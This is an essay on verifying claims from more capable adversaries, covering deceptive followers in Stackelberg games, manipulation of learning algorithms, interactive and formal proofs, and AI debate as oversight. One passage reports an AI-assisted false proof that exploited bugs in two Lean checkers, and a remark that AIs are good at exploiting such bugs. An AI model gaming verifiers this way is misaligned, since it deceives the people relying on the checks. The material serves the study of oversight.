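A leader may know that the follower is one of a few types. In an example by Gan and colleagues, a ranger can patrol one of two areas each day, and a poacher chooses one to raid. The ranger gets 1 for catching the poacher in area 1, 0.99 for catching them in area 2, and −1 for missing them. The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B, and either type loses 1 if caught. If not caught, type A gains 3 in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2, while type B gains 1 in either area.

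Against type A, the ranger should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. The poacher then breaks even in both areas, and the ranger gets 0.5 if the poacher raids area 1. The model assumes that an indifferent poacher does what suits the ranger, who can ensure this with a tiny change of strategy. Against type B, the ranger should split the time equally between the two areas and gets 0.

The ranger could easily tell honest poachers apart. If the ranger patrolled area 1 on 60 percent of days, type A would raid area 1 and type B would raid area 2. But a type A poacher who raids area 2 during this test will look like type B. The ranger then patrols both areas equally, and the poacher raids area 1 for an average gain of 1 instead of 0. The ranger gets 0 from either type.

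The ranger can prevent this by committing in advance to a policy, which is a menu with one patrol for each type the poacher might appear to be. Gan and colleagues keep almost the same patrols but give area 1 just over half the time against type B. A real type B poacher will now raid area 2, so an impostor must too. A type A poacher posing as type B would therefore lose 1/3 on average, and does better by being honest. The ranger averages 0.2475, compared with 0.25 if poachers were always honest.

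The policy works only if the impostor has to keep behaving like the type it imitates. A type A poacher planning one last raid could pass for type B, raid area 1 and gain almost 1. The ranger must therefore be able to respond to a raid that doesn't fit the poacher's apparent type, for example by going back to the heavier patrol. The ranger also needs a complete list of types. Birmpas and colleagues leave open how to compute a good policy against a follower who can invent any payoffs.

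Even with a complete list of types, Gan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can reliably come close to the best policy when there are many types, under a standard assumption about what computers can do. The problem is tractable when the number of types is fixed. A leader can always make honesty the best choice for every type by offering them all the same strategy, so the best policy that does this is at least as good for the leader as the best single strategy.

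Deception can also benefit both sides. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A follower who pretends to prefer mutual cooperation can persuade the leader to commit to cooperating. As long as the follower keeps pretending, both do better than if the follower had been honest.

### What pretending costs

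A follower usually has to give something up to mislead the leader. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Yu and Chen, 2024) describes a small game in which the leader repeatedly chooses between two actions and learns which one gives it the higher payoff. If the follower responds honestly, the leader gets 0.3 from the first action and 0.2 from the second, so it settles on the first and the follower gets 0.1. But whenever the leader tries the first action, the follower can choose a different response that reduces its own payoff by 0.05 and cuts the leader's to 0.1. The leader then settles on the second action, and the follower gets 1.

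Yu and Chen argue that a follower who can't see the leader's rewards should respond honestly, because it doesn't know how to steer the leader. This argument is less reassuring if the follower is more capable, since it may be able to work out the leader's rewards from the leader's choices.

Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, measure how much damage a follower can do with a limited budget for manipulation. The leader estimates the follower's type from noisy observations, and the follower knows the leader's method. The budget $C$ limits the total squared difference between the follower's actual responses and its honest ones. In the worst case, the leader's total loss over $T$ rounds, compared with knowing the type from the start, grows in proportion to

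$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C,T\}\}$$

With no manipulation, the leader's total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, $T$, so its average loss per round soon becomes negligible. If the manipulation budget grows in proportion to $T$, the leader may keep losing a fixed amount per round indefinitely.

No method of estimation can avoid this. If a leader could reliably tell two similar types apart, a type that preferred to be mistaken for the other would copy its behaviour, so the leader can't be accurate about both. Similarly, fully revealing play would give plaintiffs with weak cases a reason to imitate those with strong ones. However, Güçlü and colleagues find a simple averaging method that achieves the best possible growth rate even when the leader doesn't know the budget.

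They also give a case where a little manipulation helps the leader. The leader's poor method puts the follower's type at only 46 percent of its true value, while the follower wants the leader to overestimate it. A small budget lets the follower raise the estimate to 48 percent, which slightly reduces the leader's loss. With a larger budget, the manipulation harms the leader more than the better estimate helps.

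Choices are therefore better evidence of aims when the chooser gains little from how the observer later treats it, as with Spence's job applicants. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) shows how a leader can handle followers who care about the future by using methods designed for short-sighted followers but robust to some error in their responses.

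### Learning without a model of the opponent

A less capable player could learn which of its own actions work well without trying to work out what its opponent wants. In most research on this approach, the learner acts as the follower and its opponent, called the optimiser, acts as the leader, although both move at the same time in each round.

Suppose the optimiser plays $a_t$ in round $t$, the learner plays $b_t$, and the learner's payoff is $u(a_t,b_t)$. The learner's regret is the difference between what it earned and what the best single action would have earned against the same moves:

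$$\text{Regret}=\max_b\sum_t u(a_t,b)-\sum_t u(a_t,b_t)$$

A no-regret rule is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the opponent does. One popular rule, multiplicative weights, gives each action a higher probability the more it would have earned so far. With three actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected average regret after 10,000 rounds is at most about 0.02, by Hartline's bound. The rule has to choose at random, because an opponent that could predict every choice could make the chosen action worth 0 and all the others worth 1.

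No-regret rules don't require any knowledge of the opponent's aims, so they may seem safe against a more capable one. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, show that many of them are not. In a version of their example, the payoffs are as follows, with the optimiser's first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

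The optimiser would like to play Bottom against Right. But if it openly committed to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner would choose Middle. The optimiser can earn at most 0 with any open commitment, which is the game's Stackelberg value.

Suppose the learner always plays the action that would have earned the most so far, and the game lasts 1,000 rounds. The optimiser starts with 500 rounds of Top. The learner plays Left, whose total reaches 50, while Right stays at 0 and Middle falls to −500. The optimiser then plays Bottom for the rest of the game. Within 50 rounds, Left's total drops to 0 and the learner switches to Right. Middle would now give the learner 1 in every round, but its total doesn't return to 0 until the end of the game. The optimiser gets 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 over the whole game.

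The same strategy works against multiplicative weights and any other "mean-based" rule, which almost always plays actions whose total past payoffs are close to the best. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies a similar weakness in learners that rate rarely tried actions generously. The optimiser's own legal moves produce the learner's data, so it doesn't have to tamper with them.

### Swap regret

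The learner in this example has no regret at all. It earned 0 in total, and no single action would have earned more. To detect the problem, it needs a stricter measure called swap regret, which compares its earnings with what it could have earned by consistently replacing each action with another:

$$\text{Swap regret}=\max_\pi\sum_t u(a_t,\pi(b_t))-\sum_t u(a_t,b_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is a rule such as "play Middle whenever you played Right". That replacement would have earned the learner an extra 450. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) notes that such gains depend only on how often each combination of moves occurred, so the learner can calculate them without remembering the order of play.

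A no-swap-regret rule makes the average swap regret shrink towards zero by judging each action on the rounds in which the learner played it. When such a learner moves to Right, it starts a fresh record that excludes Middle's bad results from the rounds of Left. This record soon shows that Middle would give a higher payoff.

Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser facing a no-swap-regret learner can't earn more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the optimiser's moves form some mixture of Top and Bottom. If the learner has almost no swap regret, Right must be very close to its best response to that mixture. The optimiser could therefore have earned about the same by openly committing to the mixture, and no open commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value. The same is true of the rounds where the learner played Left or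 Middle.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that low swap regret is also necessary to keep an optimiser from earning more than the Stackelberg value. If a learning rule can end up with a total swap regret of $R$, an optimiser can earn $R/2$ more than that value from it in some game. Ordinary no-regret rules are enough if the players' interests are exactly opposed or the learner has only two actions.

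This protection is limited, because an optimiser can still get roughly the Stackelberg value from any no-regret learner by repeating its best commitment, which may leave the learner with very little. The learner's small mistakes can also benefit the optimiser greatly. In an example from Hartline, the learner loses 1 cent by choosing Left instead of Right, while the optimiser gains a dollar from Left. If the learner's swap regret averages half a cent per round, the optimiser may be getting 50 cents per round even though the Stackelberg value is 0.

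Low swap regret wouldn't protect the leader in Yu and Chen's game either, because the follower sees the leader's action before responding and can make an alternative look bad every time the leader tries it.

An optimiser may also need a long time. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes mean-based learners against which an optimiser needs exponentially many rounds to approach even the Stackelberg value.

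### Private types and budgets

The learner may also have private knowledge, such as what a buyer is willing to pay. Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that a seller can design a sequence of auctions to take a mean-based buyer's entire gain from trade.

Mansour and colleagues show that running a separate no-swap-regret rule for each of its types doesn't solve the buyer's problem. A seller who commits to one strategy has to use it for every type. But over a long game, different types can end up responding to different parts of the seller's play. The seller can then offer each type different terms, almost as if it knew which type it was facing.

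Mansour and colleagues solve this by treating a complete plan, which specifies what every type will do, as a single action. A learner with low swap regret over such plans is safe, but the number of plans grows very quickly. With three actions and ten types, there are 59,049 plans.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, found a more practical solution. They define "profile swap regret" and prove that a learning rule is safe from manipulation in these games exactly when it keeps this quantity low. They also give efficient rules for keeping it low, based on Blackwell's approachability method. Against these rules, an opponent's total gain from manipulation grows at most with the square root of the number of rounds, so its gain per round approaches zero. Although a learner can keep its profile swap regret low, calculating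 that regret from a record of play is computationally hard.

None of these guarantees holds in general if the learner has a limited budget. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) explains that the learner must decide whether to spend now or save, and that no rule can guarantee low regret against every opponent. Suppose a buyer can afford 50 purchases in 100 rounds, and for the first 50 rounds the seller offers items that each give the buyer a net gain of 1. If the buyer spends everything in those rounds, the seller can then offer items with a net gain of 10, and the buyer will have earned 50 instead of 500. If the buyer saves everything, the seller can offer nothing more, and the buyer will have earned nothing instead of 50. A budgeted learner can still achieve low regret if its opponent plays the same strategy throughout, but an opponent who can predict when the learner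 will spend has good reason to change strategy.

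## Which evidence stays sound however capable the adversary is?

A good learning rule can limit a player's losses, but the player can't use it to check whether a particular claim by its adversary is true. For that, the player needs evidence that the adversary could not or would not have produced if the claim were false. Some kinds of evidence meet this standard even when the adversary is far more capable, but each depends on a condition that the player has to be sure of.

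### Costs the adversary can't avoid

Suppose that offering a five-year guarantee brings a manufacturer 40 in extra profit per machine, before the expense of repairs. A buyer thinks that repairs under the guarantee cost 20 for a good machine and 60 for a bad one. Only makers of good machines would then gain by offering it, so the buyer treats the guarantee as proof of quality. The table shows what happens if the buyer is wrong about the costs:

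| | Cost to maker of good machines | Cost to maker of bad machines | Who offers the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer believes | 20 | 60 | Only makers of good machines |
| Makers of bad machines plan to close before most claims arrive | 20 | 5 | Both |
| Good machines are also expensive to repair | 50 | 5 | Only makers of bad machines |

In the last row, the guarantee proves that the machine is bad, while the buyer is certain that it is good.

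A costly signal, such as military spending in a crisis, is sound evidence if every way of faking it would lose the adversary more than it could gain. But a more capable adversary is more likely to know a worthwhile way to fake it that the observer has missed.

The observer can reduce this risk by setting the cost. The buyer could ask the maker to deposit 100 with a bank, which hands the money to the buyer if the machine breaks down within five years. If 10 percent of good machines and 80 percent of bad ones break down in that time, the deposit costs the maker of a good machine 10 on average and the maker of a bad one 80. The maker of bad machines can no longer avoid this cost by closing the company, but could still bribe whoever decides what counts as a breakdown.

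### Reading silence as bad news

Sometimes the adversary holds evidence that it can withhold but not forge. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that withholding it may achieve nothing, for the same reason that Battigalli's seller couldn't gain by proving less than a product's full quality. Suppose used cars are worth anything from 0 to 100, and every seller has an inspection report. If no seller showed the report, buyers would pay 50, so sellers of cars worth more than that would show theirs. The other cars would then be worth 25 on average, so sellers of cars worth more than 25 would show theirs too, and so on until only the worst car was left. Economists call this unravelling.

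A buyer can be safe without following this reasoning. If they never pay more than the report proves the car is worth, they can't overpay, however clever the seller is. They only have to know that the report is genuine and covers everything that matters.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which senders could disclose private information to receivers or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. How much the senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react. Those expectations were right on average, so the senders had a better understanding of the receivers than many receivers had of them.

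Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that silence is harder to interpret if the sender may have nothing to disclose. Suppose a quarter of sellers never had their car inspected and can't prove it. Out of 400 sellers, 100 have no report, and their cars are worth 50 on average. Among the 300 with reports, the 100 whose cars are worth less than 33 stay silent. Their cars are worth about 17 on average. A silent seller's car is therefore worth 33 on average, which is what buyers will pay for it, so no seller gains by behaving differently. In general, if a share $u$ of sellers have no report, the others hide any value below

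$$100\times\frac{\sqrt{u}}{1+\sqrt{u}}$$

The buyer now needs to know $u$, and a seller can exploit a mistake about it. If buyers believe that 25 percent of sellers have no report when only 4 percent really have none, they will pay 33 for silent sellers' cars worth about 20 on average. A seller who expects bad results can also avoid having the car inspected. Buyers could protect themselves by paying nothing when a seller shows no report, but they would then miss many good cars, so paying for an inspection may be better.

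### Proofs against a prover of unlimited power

Mathematical claims allow much stronger guarantees. In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover who has unlimited power and may be lying. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, but no prover can convince it of a false one except with a small probability.

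Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, showed that such proofs exist for the claim that two graphs differ. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs count as the same if relabelling the points turns one into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, but no relabelling makes them match. With thousands of points, such differences can be very hard to see. The verifier can test the prover like this:

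1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, relabels its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover says which graph it came from.
3. They repeat this 20 times, and the verifier accepts the claim only if every answer is right.

If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the relabelled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so even unlimited computing power can't improve on guessing. The probability that a cheating prover survives all 20 rounds is

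$$\left(\frac12\right)^{20}=\frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

The verifier doesn't need to know the prover's aims, strategy or depth of reasoning, but it must keep the coin tosses secret and limit the number of attempts. A cheating prover who could retry after every failure would have about a 61 percent chance of passing within a million attempts. Failing the test also proves nothing, because a prover can give wrong answers on purpose.

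The theorem IP = PSPACE, proved around 1990, shows how far this method extends. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan developed the main technique, and Adi Shamir used it to complete the proof that the two classes are equal. For many board games with a limited number of moves, deciding whether the first player can force a win is a problem in PSPACE. A weak player could therefore become almost certain that a much stronger one has a forced win, without being able to understand the winning strategy.

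The technique lets a verifier check a sum that is far too long to add up. Suppose the prover claims to know

$$H=\sum_{x_1\in\{0,1\}}\cdots\sum_{x_n\in\{0,1\}}g(x_1,\ldots,x_n)$$

where $g$ is a polynomial that the verifier can easily calculate for any one set of numbers. With 100 variables, the sum has about $10^{30}$ terms. Both sides replace every number by its remainder after division by a large prime $p$. The prover sends a polynomial $s(x_1)$, which is supposed to give the sum of all the terms with $x_1$ left open, and the verifier checks that $s(0)+s(1)=H$.

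If $H$ is false but passes this check, $s$ must be false too. The verifier then picks a random number $r$ below $p$ and asks the prover to show that $s(r)$ is correct, which is the same kind of problem with one fewer variable. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ can agree at no more than $d$ values, so a false $s$ will almost certainly give a false $s(r)$. The prover has to keep lying until numbers have replaced all the variables, and then the verifier calculates $g$ and catches the lie. The prover's total chance of escaping is at most $nd/p$. With 100 variables, degree 3 and a 40-digit prime, that is less than one in $10^{36}$.

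### Proving something without revealing more

In 1904, Japan couldn't show Russia evidence of its strength without giving away military secrets. Mathematical proofs can avoid this problem. Suppose a prover wants to show that two graphs are the same without revealing how to turn one into the other. It sends the verifier a randomly relabelled copy. The verifier picks one of the two graphs at random, and the prover must show how the copy matches it. If the graphs differ, the copy can match at most one of them, so a cheating prover fails at least half the time.

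If the graphs are the same, the verifier learns only that fact. It could have produced an identical exchange alone, by choosing a graph and then relabelling it. A proof with this property is called zero-knowledge. Goldreich and colleagues proved that, if secure encryption is possible, every statement with a short, easily checked proof also has a zero-knowledge proof.

A zero-knowledge proof wouldn't have been enough for Japan. It could have shown that a secret list of regiments added up to a certain number of soldiers, but Russia would still have had to trust that the list described the real army.

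### Paying for correct answers

A verifier who knows what the prover wants can use simpler tests. *Rational Proofs* (Azar, 2012) describes a system in which the prover tries to earn as much as possible, and is neither honest nor malicious. The verifier pays it from a fixed budget, under rules that give the prover the highest expected reward only if the verifier learns the right answer.

Suppose the verifier wants to know what fraction $p$ of an enormous set of cases pass some test. The prover states a fraction $q$. The verifier tests one case chosen at random and pays $1-(1-q)^2$ if it passes and $1-q^2$ if it fails. On average, the prover earns

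$$1-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2$$

which is highest when $q=p$. A single test is therefore enough to make the truth the most profitable answer.

However, the incentive can be weak. With a budget of \$1,000 and a true figure of 30 percent, a prover that claims 40 percent loses only \$10 on average. If the false figure would earn it \$50 elsewhere, it will lie. Claiming 30.1 percent costs it only a tenth of a cent. So the verifier needs an upper limit on what the prover could gain by deceiving it, as the buyer of a guaranteed machine does.

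### A proof in 17 million lines

Computer-checked proofs work without questions or payments. The prover writes out every logical step in a formal language, and a program checks each one. In Lean, the most popular such language among mathematicians, a small program called the kernel does the checking. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) says that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres took about 20 years of human work and has 500,000 lines. In 2026, AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

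On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had made it with the company's AI model Claude. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the proof came as about 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

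The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained an expert-checked statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers accepted every step. They worked on an export that couldn't run any code, so a malicious program hidden in the original files couldn't have interfered.

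None of this required anyone to understand the proof, or to trust Alpöge or Claude. The checks show that the theorem is true, but Torres notes that they don't explain why.

### What exactly did the computer check?

A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ when $n$ is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement fails when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all zero. A computer-checked disproof would be valid but would have no bearing on Fermat's theorem.

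In an online discussion of *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026), a user describes an AI system that disproved a formal version of a conjecture about positive integers by using zero. The system itself pointed out that this didn't disprove the original conjecture.

Other statements are much harder to check. A formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the most complicated definitions. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that all the code did, but readers could easily have assumed so.

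A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that an accompanying written proof is correct. An AI translating the written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean's kernel accepts it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's written and formal proofs of a result about fluid flow don't match. The Lean version is enough to establish that the theorem is true, but anyone who wants to reuse the written argument has to check it separately.

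### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that other people had written in a different programming language. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs and that the proof exploited both. According to Lean (2026), the kernel's bug would have let a malicious program prove any theorem.

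Two independent checkers protect very well against accidental errors. If each wrongly accepted one random faulty proof in a million, both would accept only one in a trillion. But a prover who knows of a bug in each checker can write a proof that triggers both.

According to Openwall (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, commented that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". But Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

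Joachim Breitner has since supervised Claude in writing a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Two risks remain, according to de Moura (2026) in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*: the proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and the software that turns con-leche into a working program may have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to produce a second version, con-ron, in a different programming language, and to prove that it follows the same method. Both versions checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

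### Can two opposed experts help?

Few questions outside mathematics have formal proofs, but an observer may be able to consult two experts who want opposite things. If both hold the same genuine documents, the expert the truth favours will produce them. Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that this competition can protect even a decision maker who doesn't suspect that a silent expert is hiding something. But if the experts can claim anything without evidence or penalty, the decision maker learns nothing from their opposed claims.

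*Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) studies experts who can lie but lose more when they tell bigger lies. Suppose a city has to choose between two bridge designs, A and B, and $x$ measures how much better A is (negative if B is better). Two experts know $x$. One wants A and the other wants B, and each gains 9 if the city chooses their design. An expert who misstates $x$ by $d$ loses $d^2$, so neither will misstate it by more than 3, because they would lose more than the 9 they could gain.

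If the experts report 4 and −1, then $x$ must be between 1 and 2, so A is better. The city can conclude this without knowing how the experts chose their reports. But if lying costs only a quarter as much as the city thinks, each expert could be off by as much as 6, and $x$ could be anywhere from −2 to 5.

Even when the costs are known, the reports may not settle the answer. If the reports are 2 and −1, $x$ could be anywhere between them. In the equilibria that Vaccari finds most plausible, each expert sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, and the decision maker sometimes chooses wrongly. When the two experts are in similar positions, the decision maker follows the one who makes the more extreme claim.

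This method also depends on the experts remaining opposed. If they could secretly agree to share the winner's profits, they could coordinate their reports, and the city would have no reason to trust those reports.

### Debate between AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed using the same idea to supervise AI systems that people can't check directly. Two AIs debate a question, and a person decides who wins. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large piece of software. Its opponent claims that one function gives the wrong result. The dispute narrows to one step of the calculation and eventually to the version of a software library in use, which a person can easily look up.

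The person therefore needs to check very little. If the debaters divide an argument of a million steps into ten parts, then divide the disputed part into ten, and so on, only one step is left to check after six rounds. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle much harder questions this way if both debaters are powerful enough.

An honest debater may still lose because it can't find the mistake in its opponent's argument. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, and divides this into a thousand smaller claims, each that the number has no factor in a certain range. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so the honest debater knows that at least one of the smaller claims is false but may not be able to work out which. If only one is false, a guess has a one in a thousand chance of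 finding it. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues report arose naturally in earlier experiments with debate.

Their solution, prover-estimator debate, makes the debater who presents the argument find the mistake instead. The prover divides its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator assigns each a probability of being true. The prover must choose one probability and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If the argument is obfuscated, the estimator can give many of its parts low probabilities. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it can't reliably show which probability is wrong, and it loses.

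Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover has. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion much. An argument that needs all 100 of its parts to be true is only 37 percent likely to hold if each part is independently 99 percent likely to be true. The judge may therefore reject such an argument even when it is correct.

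An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three of the researchers later found and fixed it. The corrected theorem still assumes that people judge the small questions correctly. It allows both debaters, the prover and the estimator, to be far more capable than the judge, but an estimator much weaker than the prover isn't guaranteed to catch it.

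### Intentions and future conduct

These methods are least useful for finding out what an adversary wants and what it will do next. A government can let inspectors watch it destroy 100 missiles, but it can't give them a document proving that it won't build more. Even if it has no plans to, it may change its mind. A debate about its intentions can't end in a fact that the judge can look up, because the only direct evidence is in the planners' minds.

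A computer program is a partial exception. If its code will not change, a formal proof can establish that it will never do a certain thing, such as send data to another machine, but someone has to define that thing precisely first. Proving that a program will never harm its users requires deciding what counts as harm, and the program could still do something that the definition left out.

An observer can sometimes make intentions matter less by changing what the adversary stands to gain. If the government deposits \$10 billion that it will lose if it builds new missiles, the inspectors need to know only that the missiles are worth less to it than the money, not whether it is sincere. They can judge this more easily if the government wants the missiles to save money on other weapons than if it secretly plans a war.

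## Can a player do better by ignoring what it sees?

An observer who can't check an adversary's evidence can sometimes do just as well by ignoring it, even when the evidence is genuine and complete. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, regards both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but must report the full result. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

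Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. If an investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict the 30 percent who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three out of every seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty and 30 innocent. An incriminating result makes guilt 50 percent likely, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The model assumes that an undecided judge convicts, which the prosecutor could ensure by incriminating slightly fewer innocent people. The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants, even though the judge knows that only 30 percent are guilty.

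The concavification theorem gives the same figure. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 if the judge's belief in guilt is below 50 percent and 1 otherwise. A string pulled tight over the graph of this payoff rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 50 percent, so its height at 30 percent is 0.6.

The judge decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, convicting 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. Acquitting everyone would also have been right in 70 cases. The judge reasons correctly, but the prosecutor has designed the evidence so that only the prosecution benefits from it.

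A judge who is wrong about how an investigation was designed can do worse than one who ignores the evidence. Suppose the prosecutor secretly makes the investigation incriminate six out of seven innocent people. The judge still thinks incriminating results are right half the time, and so convicts 90 of the 100 defendants and reaches the right verdict for only 40 of the 100.

The conviction rate alone doesn't show how much manipulation has gone on. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), a new prosecutor knows only that the court convicts 40 percent of defendants. If earlier prosecutors designed their investigations as well as possible, half of those convicted were guilty and none of those acquitted were, so 20 percent of all defendants were guilty. But as many as 70 percent of defendants could have been guilty, if everyone convicted was guilty and the judge acquitted the others on evidence that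 left guilt almost 50 percent likely.

The judge can do much better by announcing a stricter standard and keeping to it. If the judge convicts only when guilt is at least 90 percent likely, the prosecutor can incriminate only about three innocent people in 100 defendants, and the judge is right about 97 of them. But the judge has to acquit when a result makes guilt 60 percent likely, even though convicting would be the better choice at that point. The strategy also requires that the prosecutor be able to run a more accurate investigation. If only a crude test exists, the strict judge acquits everyone.

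### Out of reach of threats

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that not receiving a message can be an advantage, because a threat can change what people do only if it reaches them. Suppose an extortionist demands 30 and threatens to do 50 worth of damage, which would cost the extortionist 5 to carry out. If the victim receives the threat and believes it, the victim will pay. But if the extortionist knows the victim is travelling and can't receive messages, making the threat is pointless and carrying it out would only waste 5.

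Ignoring letters protects the victim only if the extortionist knows the victim ignores them. An extortionist who thinks the victim has read the letter and refused may do the damage to make the next threat more credible, and the victim then loses 50 instead of 30. Pretending not to have read the letter is also risky, because a more capable extortionist may detect the pretence. A victim who really can't receive letters doesn't have this problem, since there is no response for the extortionist to predict, but will also miss useful messages, such as a neighbour's warning about a fire.

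### A waiter between the players

A player can also learn more by arranging to see less. In *Bayesian Elicitation*, Whitmeyer (2019) uses Cho and Kreps's example of a bully who sees what a stranger orders for breakfast and decides whether to fight. The payoffs are the same as before, but only two thirds of strangers are surly and the rest are wimps. If the bully sees the order, no equilibrium gives him any useful information, because wimps would copy any order that kept them safe. His best choice is never to fight, which is right two thirds of the time.

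Now suppose the bully can't see the order and relies on a neutral waiter. If the stranger orders beer, the waiter always advises against fighting. If the stranger orders quiche, the waiter tosses a coin to decide whether to recommend a fight. A wimp who orders quiche gets 3 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 2, which is the same as he gets by ordering beer and avoiding a fight. Wimps are therefore willing to order quiche, while surly men still prefer beer. The bully fights half the wimps and no surly men, so he is right five sixths of the time.

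The coin leaves wimps indifferent between quiche and beer, so a wimp who disliked fighting slightly more than the bully thought would switch to beer. The bully can allow for this by having the waiter recommend a fight after only 40 percent of quiche orders. A wimp then gets 2.2 from quiche and 2 from beer, and the bully is still right 80 percent of the time.

This method works even if the stranger reasons much more deeply than the bully. The waiter's rule is public, so the stranger gains nothing by predicting how the bully will interpret an order. But the bully needs to know roughly what the stranger wants. The waiter must also be honest, because a stranger who could bribe the waiter would order quiche and never have to fight.

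Whitmeyer proves that when the receiver has only two possible actions, a well-designed filter is as good for the receiver as being able to promise in advance how to respond to each message. The filter recommends one of the two actions, and a receiver who disobeyed one of the recommendations would take the same action every time. The receiver could do that without a filter, so disobeying can't be better than following the best filter. With three or more actions, the receiver may refuse to follow a recommendation that reveals the sender's type, so a promise can be better for the receiver than a filter.

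Whitmeyer gives university admissions as a practical example. An application form can ask for exact test scores, broad grades or no scores at all, and the choice affects how applicants behave.

Even free and accurate information can hurt a receiver who has no filter. In another of Whitmeyer's examples, the receiver's average payoff falls from 0.82 to 0.69 once the probability of one state exceeds 36 percent. The receiver is then too confident for the sender's messages to make a difference, and the sender stops conveying anything useful. Suppose the probability starts at exactly 36 percent, and a free test will raise it to 38 percent five times out of six and lower it to 26 percent otherwise. Taking the test cuts the average payoff from 0.82 to 0.77. In games with two actions, however, learning more first never hurts a receiver who can design a filter afterwards.

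### Arguments from a better arguer

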